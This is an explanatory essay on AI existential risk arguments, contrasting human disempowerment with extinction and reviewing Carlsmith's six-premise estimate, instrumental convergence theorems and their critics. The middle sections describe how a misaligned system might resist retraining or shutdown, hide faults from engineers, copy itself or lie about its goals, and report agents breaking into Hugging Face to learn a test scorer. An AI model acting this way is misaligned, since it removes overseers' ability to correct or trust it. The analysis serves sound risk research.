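# Why arguments about power-seeking AI name disempowerment rather than extinction as their outcome

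## Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe defined

Some researchers hold that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that it will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Their arguments often start from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power and resources. Misaligned power-seeking occurs when faults in AI systems' objectives lead the systems to gather power in ways their designers never intended. If systems more capable than people took this far enough, people could lose control of their own future.

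What would happen to people after that is a separate question. Extinction, disempowerment, takeover and existential catastrophe are different outcomes, though writers on the subject sometimes treat them as one, so it matters a great deal which of them an argument supports.

### The four terms

Human extinction means that no living humans remain. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on what that word refers to, draws a comparison with the dodo, which went extinct when the last dodo died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions of people without causing extinction. A disaster that left survivors unable to have children would not amount to extinction until the last of them had died.

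Anyone estimating the probability of extinction must also decide how to treat some unusual cases. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of a takeover, as a result of that takeover. It counts people as alive if they agree to have their brains scanned and run on a computer, but as dead if an AI system rewires them without consent so thoroughly that someone very different results.

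Human disempowerment means that humanity as a whole loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes of AI systems "permanently disempowering" roughly all of humanity. For Sienicki and Sienicki, permanence means that people lose both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to machines is not enough to disempower humanity. A government that lets software run its power grid keeps its power as long as it can change the software's instructions or replace it. But humanity could be disempowered even while parliaments and courts continued to sit, if their decisions no longer affected anything important. Sienicki and Sienicki add that disempowered people could be numerous and materially prosperous.

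An AI takeover is one route to disempowerment, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. Redwood Research's narrower definition also requires that the systems act egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls them. This excludes a coup that a general stages with obedient robots. It also excludes cases where AI systems pay for their power and largely keep their side of the bargains. Gradual disempowerment is another route, in which humans lose influence as they rely more on AI, without any single act of seizure.

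Existential catastrophe is a different sort of term because it is evaluative as well as descriptive. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and distinguishes three kinds: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation beyond recovery, and the survival of civilisation in a terrible form that it cannot escape. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a similar, earlier definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

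Ord's definition uses "humanity" broadly. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that people may give rise to, so the definition does not depend on the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the species would fail. Humans will die out eventually whatever they do, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. If humans evolved into another species, or gave way to successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, nothing terrible need have happened. The definition would also leave out cases that seem about as bad as extinction, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence.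 Greaves instead assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad or worse, whether or not humanity dies out.

The other word, "potential", poses a problem for arguments about AI. If humanity's potential is measured by the best future still open to it, a takeover might destroy none of it, because the AI systems in charge could still bring about a splendid future if they chose to. Carlsmith compares this with his own freedom to jump out of a window, which he has but will not use. Counting any large drop in the expected value of the future as an existential catastrophe avoids this problem, but then the discovery that the universe is much smaller than people had thought would also qualify. Carlsmith leaves the matter unresolved and uses a looser definition, an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths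 along which civilisation could *realistically* develop. Greaves is more hopeful about the expected-value approach, and suggests that on the best understanding of "potential" it is equivalent to Ord's.

Someone alive just after a takeover could not be certain that it would be permanent. Greaves makes this point about a global dictatorship, which might seem secure and still turn out to be short-lived. However it is worded, the claim that a loss of power is permanent is a forecast, and it needs evidence beyond what shows that the loss has occurred.

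### How the outcomes overlap

If AI systems take power and kill everyone, humanity has also been disempowered, because no humans are left to make decisions. But people could also lose control of their future and survive. The probability that an AI takeover causes disempowerment must therefore be at least as high as the probability that it causes extinction, whatever one believes about how AI systems would behave.

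Suppose there are 100 AI takeovers, none of which is ever reversed. In 25 of them everyone dies, and in the other 75 at least some people survive under systems they cannot remove. All 100 are cases of disempowerment, but only 25 are cases of extinction. This proportion is close to an estimate by Redwood Research, which guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time but warns that the topic is very speculative. A more pessimistic estimate of 90 extinctions would still leave 100 cases of disempowerment.

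To get from here to the chance that extinction comes about in this way, one multiplies:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

If disempowerment by takeover had a probability of 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, extinction by takeover would have a probability of 2.5%. The last factor in the formula, the extinction step, is the probability that AI systems that disempowered humanity would also kill everyone, either while taking power or afterwards. An argument that shows only that takeover is likely does not establish how large that factor is.

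The outcomes nearly nest, with extinction inside disempowerment and disempowerment inside existential catastrophe. The table sets out some cases, including ones that don't fit neatly.

| What happens | Humans extinct? | Humanity disempowered? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, everyone dies, little of value follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takeover, people survive, the future is poor | No | Yes | Yes |
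| AI takeover, people survive, the future is good | No | Yes | No |
| AI takeover, everyone dies, flourishing successors follow | Yes | Yes | No, on Greaves's account |
| An accident kills everyone, with no AI seeking power | Yes | Only in that nobody is left to decide | Yes, if nothing of comparable value follows |
| Nuclear war leaves survivors at subsistence for good | No | Not by AI | Yes |

The inequality applies only to takeovers, because an accident involving AI could cause extinction without one. Bostrom discusses Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. If a laboratory made a comparable mistake with a human virus, on the advice of an AI model that had no aims of its own, AI would have contributed to human extinction without any system having sought or gained power. Sienicki and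 Sienicki also treat deliberate misuse and organisational failure as pathways separate from the misbehaviour of autonomous systems. A person who thought such disasters fairly likely and takeovers very unlikely could consistently consider extinction from AI more probable than disempowerment by AI systems.

Some disasters that look like accidents don't belong in this class. Bostrom's list of sudden disasters includes a superintelligent machine whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The makers blundered, but the case belongs with the takeovers because the person died as a result of the system gathering resources for its objective.

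An AI takeover that leads to a good future need not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that the loss would be much smaller if there were grounds for optimism about what the systems would do with their power. They might be conscious and live well, or share some human values. Greaves argues that even if AI systems without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the systems went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. So extinction is not always an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential, but they state that this assumes extinction would end humanity's prospects, and that anyone who accepts that successors could carry those prospects forward must revise the classification.

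"Humanity is disempowered" and "an existential catastrophe has occurred" are therefore separate claims, and someone who infers one from the other needs to give a reason. This doesn't make it likely that a takeover would turn out well.

### Deaths and control of the future

When people are asked how bad an AI takeover would be, they tend to answer one of two questions without saying which. One is how many people now alive would die, and the other is who or what would decide the long-run future.

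Redwood Research estimates that an average AI takeover would kill about half of all living people. Of the hundred takeovers, 25 end in extinction, which accounts for about half of that toll. In the other 75, around 35% of people die on average, in the struggle for power or in the industrial expansion that might follow (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). Deaths range from almost none to everyone, but humans lose control in all hundred cases. Redwood Research therefore thinks that a moderate disagreement about deaths, even one between 25% and 90% of the population, should usually make little difference to what people do now, because the survivors would be disempowered anyway and the future would probably be much worse.

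A catastrophe's death toll and the long-term potential it destroys have to be assessed separately. Sienicki and Sienicki contrast a large, healthy population that has permanently lost all influence with one that has suffered extraordinary losses but could still rebuild a working civilisation. The second case is far worse by death toll, but it may not be an existential catastrophe when judged by long-term potential.

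Greaves observes that most of the loss in an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future that follows, or would have followed. By contrast, people call an ordinary disaster such as the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe partly because of the deaths in the event itself. How heavily the loss of the future weighs depends on one's ethics. If the goodness of a world is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, losing an immense future population is far worse than the deaths of eight billion people. On theories that count an outcome as bad only if it is bad for somebody, it is less obvious how bad extinction would be, because people who never exist cannot be harmed. Yet Greaves notes that even those who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad are likely to count some other outcomes as existential catastrophes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. The objection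 to losing control therefore does not have to depend on the objection to extinction.

Everyday usage blurs these distinctions, often through the term "existential risk", which many readers take to mean a risk to human existence. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction" whenever one means extinction.

Public warnings about AI often name extinction as the outcome. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that if governments do not step in to halt development, "human extinction is the default". It also cites a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, according to which loss of control over general AI systems "could pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". Carlsmith's argument, the best-known attempt to set out the case premise by premise, goes from power-seeking to the permanent disempowerment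 of humanity, and from there to existential catastrophe. He mentions extinction as one means by which AI systems might gain power, but remarks that their main route to power could as easily be peaceful, through the sale of useful goods and services. The argument does not require that everyone die. It is puzzling at first that the more careful statement of the same danger names the less dramatic outcome.

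## What instrumental convergence predicts about humans

Carlsmith's argument names disempowerment rather than extinction largely because it starts from instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what helps agents achieve their goals. The claim bears on people because they can get in an agent's way, and an agent can stop them from interfering without killing them.

### The thesis

Stephen Omohundro set out the idea of instrumental convergence in *The basic AI drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it its best-known wording in *The superintelligent will* (2012). An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

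Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence does not settle what it wants. An AI system could be extremely intelligent, writes Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and want nothing more than to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. On this view people should be humble about predicting such a system's ends, but they can still predict some of its means. Carlsmith, following Omohundro and Bostrom, lists five:

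- self-preservation, since an agent that no longer exists can do little for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning the prevention of changes to its goals, since an agent with new goals will stop working for the old ones;
- improvement of its own cognitive abilities;
- better technology;
- more resources.

Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Omohundro and Bostrom made little explicit use of the word "power". Later writers used it to cover most or all of the goals on the list, because achieving any of them leaves an agent better able to get what it wants. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, and says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

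Philosophers dispute some items on the list. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject goal preservation, arguing that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of instrumental reasoning. If they are right, an AI system has one less reason to resist retraining, but it could still have a reason to resist people who would switch it off without changing its goals. Gallow is sceptical about most of the list but finds that instrumental rationality does favour preserving one's desires.

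Carlsmith's version is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers only what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (*advanced* capability), make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives (agentic *planning*), and understand what they could do with power over people and the world (*strategic* awareness). If some of such a system's misaligned behaviour comes from strategic planning towards faulty objectives, Carlsmith expects that, by default, there are physically possible circumstances in which it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend, though those circumstances may never arise.

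He calls this claim empirical, not conceptual. He can imagine an APS system that skilfully pursues a bad objective and never considers a plan to grab power. Training might even produce such systems, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they see. But the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, plan using that understanding, and still pass over every plan of this kind. This strikes Carlsmith as "a delicate dance". He also says this part of the argument is one of those where its abstractions are most likely to mislead, because the argument needs a strong notion of planning and people may slip into using a weaker one.

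Instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, and the early evidence for it is modest. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and rewarded neither side for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers then learned to get over the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how much the agents planned, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from taking resources.

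More recent evidence comes from far more capable systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. Such incidents fit the thesis, because they show that capable agents sometimes take access nobody has given them when it helps with a task. But they don't show agents pursuing lasting power over people for the sake of long-term goals. They also aren't evidence for the extinction step, because they don't show what AI systems would do with people who could no longer stop them.

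### From useful power to lost control

The claim that power is useful does not by itself predict anything about humans. Carlsmith illustrates what else is needed with an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but so far the system is not trying to gain or keep power, and Carlsmith sees no threat to humanity's future.

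First, extra power has to advance the system's goal, and the system's time horizon has to be long enough to benefit from it. If the system could route electricity to town A more reliably with extra computing capacity, it would have a reason to acquire some. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to stop and accumulate technology, because that would delay the milk.

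Carlsmith thinks that short horizons could make AI systems safer for this reason, though he doubts that developers can rely on them. People have long-term projects, such as running factories and companies, and will want machines to take these over. Training on tasks with many steps also seems likely to produce systems that look far ahead. And a very capable system might do a lot of harm in a short time.

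Next, the system's goal must conflict with what people want, as it does here because the residents of town B want electricity too. The system doesn't have to dislike humans or have any view about them. But Tarsney allows that future AI agents could have values close enough to human ones that any power they gained would be benign.

Once the engineers notice what happens during storms, the conflict will make them want to retrain or replace the system. From the system's perspective, their ability to do so threatens its goal, provided that it understands this and that the correction would come soon enough to affect anything it cares about. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist removal. A strategic agent with a conflicting goal would work against the people trying to contain it.

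The system can then secure its goal by removing the engineers' ability to correct it. To do this, it needs a course of action that would work and whose drawbacks it would accept. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to have more reason to cooperate, since they would find power harder to get, keep and use. There must also be no easier way to protect the goal. If the system could simply hide the fault, the engineers would still be able to shut it down but wouldn't know that they should.

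Human disempowerment requires more than an engineer losing control of one grid. The loss of control must spread until people can no longer correct important systems anywhere, and Carlsmith makes that a separate premise.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that people lose the ability to correct the systems. Carlsmith's examples of unintended power-seeking include making backup copies, lying about goals, manipulating politics, taking over factories, increasing human reliance on AI and directly overpowering people. Most of the methods on his list leave people alive. The argument implies that an AI system has a reason to choose a method that works, but doesn't establish which one. Killing everyone would end human interference, but if people have already lost every means of interfering, the system has no further reason to kill them to prevent correction.

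Someone who expects extinction must therefore add a premise, for instance that surviving humans would remain a threat, or that the systems would want the resources people live on. Tarsney gives three separate reasons why a superhuman agent that wants power might be catastrophic. Its success might disempower humanity, which could be terrible in itself. Achieving its final goal might be disastrous for people. Or its best means of getting power might include "wiping us out or enslaving us". Even this last possibility doesn't always lead to extinction, because enslaved people are disempowered but alive.

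### A formal version

Some critics suspect that fears of power-seeking AI come from picturing machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer them with mathematics. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Researchers usually fix the rewards and look for the best policy, but Turner and colleagues fix the layout of the states, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most of them.

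A simplified example shows the idea. An agent stands at a fork. One path leads to a hall with three rooms off it, and the agent can enter any one of them and stay there for good. The other path leads to a single room, where it must also stay. The agent is patient and cares only about where it ends up. Nobody knows its goals, so let the value of each room be an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties vanishingly unlikely. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie down the first path:

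P(the best room lies down the first path) = 3/4

Suppose an agent must choose between a path to three rooms and a path to a single room, which stands for being switched off. If its goal is to reach one of the four rooms, chosen at random, it will prefer to stay on in three quarters of cases. With 99 rooms down the first path, the share would be 99%.

The theorem does not require the values to be drawn independently. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The largest value is down the first path in 18 of them and in the single room in the other 6. Turner and colleagues count in this way when they say that something holds for "most" reward functions. Whatever the rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the path with more end states as favour the path with fewer.

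They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If room values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the single room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. An agent that heads for the hall is seeking power in this sense, even if it only wants a particular room.

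Turner and colleagues apply their results to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but letting the score function vary. Being eaten by a ghost leads to one fixed "game over" screen, whereas a living player can reach thousands of lasting outcomes. For most score functions, a player maximizing long-run average reward should therefore avoid dying right away.

These results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks and trained systems are rarely like that, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

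The fork example also has only one agent in it. If there were a guard, the agent might have to get past him to reach the hall, or might need his help to open the doors, and we can't tell which from the number of rooms. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking tends to disempower others.

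We can infer even less about survival from the result. If all three rooms off the hall are futures in which people live on without power, none of the agent's possible goals leads to extinction. If the same rooms are labeled as futures with no people, three quarters of the goals lead to extinction. The layout and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so any conclusion about extinction has to come from the labels.

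### Is useful power worth pursuing?

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects to this inference, as does Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Gallow could achieve more of his ends if he were a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than he values the money. Thorstad would find money useful too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow suspects that people who say an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power are sliding from the easier claim, that having power would be valuable to it, to the harder one, that pursuing power would be rational.

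Carlsmith's partial reply is that most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People show restraint in large part because they have roughly equal abilities, live under laws and social pressures, and have ethical constraints that they care about for their own sake. A system that could get power easily and lacked those constraints might behave differently.

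Gallow anticipates something like this reply. He argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires, which we can't know according to the orthogonality thesis. This seems right about some drawbacks, such as an agent's dislike of deceiving people, but less convincing about others, such as the risk that the deception fails, which depends much more on the agent's skill than on what it wants.

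Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. He counts an action as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked among her options at random. He finds that she is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires, and choosing actions that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such, though in particular decisions these may coincide with having more choices.

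Gallow concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. This objection applies to both disempowerment and extinction, because it casts doubt on whether the superintelligence would seek power at all. His second objection is specific to disempowerment. He argues that if power is the ability to pursue one's own ends, what counts as power depends on those ends, and there is no reason to assume that the superintelligence's power and humanity's are zero-sum.

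### How much power?

Thorstad objects that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. Most people want to be paid for their work, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. So he argues that the case for existential risk needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some goals to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

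An agent with slightly wrong goals wouldn't disempower humans. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. Thorstad says the misalignment would have to be far more drastic. The system might assign much too little disvalue to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm.

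Thorstad grants that training sometimes goes wrong. One agent, trained to minimize the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But these agents were simple, and Thorstad thinks systems trained broadly on human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he takes from Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

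GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do. Carlsmith argues that capable systems will probably come to understand what people want by default, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A system with dangerous goals could therefore give the same answer as GPT-4o. Thorstad remarks that a system hoping to disempower humanity would gain little by telling anyone. His exchange does count against the old fear that machines would kill people by following instructions literally, because they couldn't understand them any other way. But it doesn't show which goals training produces, and the case for disempowerment depends heavily on those goals.

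Thorstad's objection concerns disempowerment, the outcome in his definition. If it succeeds, it also rules out extinction through a deliberate takeover, because a system that never seeks that much power never gets to decide what happens to everyone. It does not address extinction through accidents or misuse.

### Do the theorems help?

Thorstad accepts that the mathematics of Turner and colleagues is correct but denies that it establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He objects in part that their result, read naturally, shows only that agents will tend to avoid being shut down. That would matter a great deal once an agent was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that many agents would try. The objection is fair when applied to disempowering humanity as a whole. Still, an agent that resists shutdown for a fairly modest goal has already removed one way people might correct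 it, so the result has some bearing on control.

A second complaint is that counting end states makes the threat too easy to fix. Thorstad imagines adding to the agent's environment a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can move about freely and count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than anywhere else, so by the logic of the theorem most goals favour going there. One could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. This sounds absurd because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and this applies to the original argument about shutdown too.

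Thorstad's deepest objection is to the argument's use of rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, since nothing in his character or upbringing made the swap a realistic possibility. Listing more crimes he might commit would add to the rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, most rearrangements of an AI system's values may favour avoiding shutdown even though its training made those rearrangements very unlikely.

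Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking. Their theorem describes what to expect of an agent when we know nothing about its goals. People who train AI systems know something about those goals, but whether they know enough depends on facts about training that the theorem doesn't cover.

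The complaint about rearranged goals applies less to Carlsmith's version, because he asks what a capable planner would do if its objectives were already faulty, rather than drawing goals at random. Thorstad can reply that the fault would have to be severe, but then the two disagree about how AI training turns out.

### What survives of the thesis

Tarsney wrote partly in answer to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He thinks there is something right about convergence, and tries to prove it under weaker assumptions than those of Turner and colleagues. His agent faces a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out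 no pattern of preferences, and gives zero probability to total indifference.

On Tarsney's account, a position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes available. In the simplest case, the agent can do everything it could do from some other position, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent choosing between two such positions is more likely than not to choose the more powerful one. If the extra power extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as a large stock of money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival usually fits the pattern too, at least with some idealisation, because a living agent could always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

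This appears to contradict Gallow, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as power. Gallow also finds that random agents favour having more choices later. He denies that this is power-seeking in any natural sense of the word, while Tarsney bases his definition of power on much the same thing.

Tarsney also shows that the result is limited, because many positions can't be ranked by power at all. With four possible outcomes, one position might let an agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, while another might let it raise any one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 to it and the others worth 1, does better by eliminating the bad outcome (an expected value of 1) than by boosting a good one (5/6). An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth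 1 and the others worth 0, does better by boosting the good outcome (1/2) than by eliminating a bad one (1/3). Which position is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goals, even though the thesis was supposed to apply regardless of them.

Most choices in ordinary life involve trade-offs like this, so the thesis may predict little about them. Tarsney thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, or something close to it. Absolute power here means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that cares about outcomes at all could do no better than that, though it might pass up the chance if taking it required large sacrifices or if its situation was already comfortable. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world with many strong rivals, where a bid for power is risky and rules out other good options. The argument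 that AI will disempower humans therefore relies on the prediction that some AI systems will one day have near-total power within reach.

Even then, one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents become at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way, because one can then secure an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. This is the situation in the argument about correction, where people would intervene if they could. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out formally when an agent has reason to disempower the rest.

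He also warns against demanding too much certainty. He thinks a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That works as a reply to critics who show only that convergence is unproven, but not to Thorstad's claim that training makes catastrophic goals unlikely. Tarsney says he is unsure how hard it will be to align AI agents reliably.

Another objection applies to the prediction of extinction but not to that of disempowerment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that AI systems might want power to some extent without wanting it strongly enough to seek the destruction of humanity. They compare such systems to nation-states, which can seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors, since they may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system with a similarly modest concern for people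 might take control from them and let them live. To infer extinction from power-seeking, one would have to show that the system's concern was even weaker, or that keeping people alive would interfere with its other goals enough to outweigh that concern.

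## How disempowerment became a separate premise

In some of the best-known early warnings about AI, a machine's pursuit of resources leads directly to human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that an AI need not hate or love people, and that they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humanity could easily go extinct soon after a machine seeking ever more resources took over, because human bodies contain some useful resources and people depend on many more to live.

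Later statements put the loss of control first. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) tells two stories, and in the slower one people gradually lose any real ability to steer their society. The main argument of Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) ends with AI systems gaining control of humanity's future, and does not specify how many people would still be alive.

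This looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind. Bostrom's 2002 definition already covered futures in which people survive but their potential is drastically curtailed. Carlsmith cites all four writers, along with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Ord, as people who worry that advanced AI will destroy humanity's long-term potential. The public heard a blunter version, as in 2014, when the BBC ran Hawking's warning under the headline that AI "could end mankind".

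Carlsmith mentions that Tom Adamczewski, Ben Garfinkel and, at one time, Ngo suggested that the case for existential risk from misaligned AI had "shifted" or "drifted". He agrees that it has in places, but reports that for him and various people he knows, the core has stayed much the same: advanced agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were faulty, they might by default have incentives to disempower humans. This is weak evidence of what anyone meant in 2008, because it is one participant's recollection, phrased in the vocabulary of his own report. It also mainly concerns matters other than the choice between extinction and disempowerment, such as the claim that AI capabilities will leap ahead suddenly or end up concentrated in one place, which some people treat as essential to the argument and he does not.

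The two changes are probably connected, though. If a single machine suddenly became powerful enough to reshape the planet, the natural question would be what it would do with the people. Carlsmith doesn't assume fast or sudden progress, a single dominant system, or a machine that repeatedly improves itself. If many systems overtake people over a period of years, the more obvious question is who is in charge.

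### The six premises

Carlsmith divides the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
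| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
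| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises give the probability of permanent disempowerment:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 5.4%

The catastrophe premise then brings the total down to about 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for dangerous cases that don't fit the premises, such as someone building an APS system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to do so.

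His 65% for premise 1 is a personal forecast that draws on other research at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked. His main doubt about premise 2 is that collections of specialised programs could do the work without forming a system that plans and understands its strategic position. He finds premise 3 harder to judge. Developers might eliminate many tendencies towards power-seeking by penalising them heavily in training, and ordinary testing should expose many of the faulty systems before deployment.

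To explain why people might deploy dangerous systems, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping people, and they would seize power if it got them more food. If a pandemic broke out, people would face strong pressure to use them. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it. As people used the chimpanzees for more purposes, the chimpanzees would have more opportunities to take power.

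Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on the numbers. When he substitutes low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. The catastrophe premise can't account for much of the rise, because raising it from 95% to 100% would have moved the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. The rest must have come from the earlier premises, or from routes to catastrophe outside the argument.

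He also worries about the method. People may fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises had come true, and so treat the later ones as less likely than they should. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises will push the total down whatever the subject. As a partial check, he restates the argument in an appendix with only three premises:

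0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 4.6%

The short version gives a total close to the original, but it loses some information. Its last premise is that misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that constitutes an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith gives this 20%. Someone who gave it 5% might think that people would keep control, or that they would lose it to systems that would run things well. In the longer version, the first view is a doubt about premise 5 and the second is a doubt about premise 6. Carlsmith's own doubts are almost all about premise 5.

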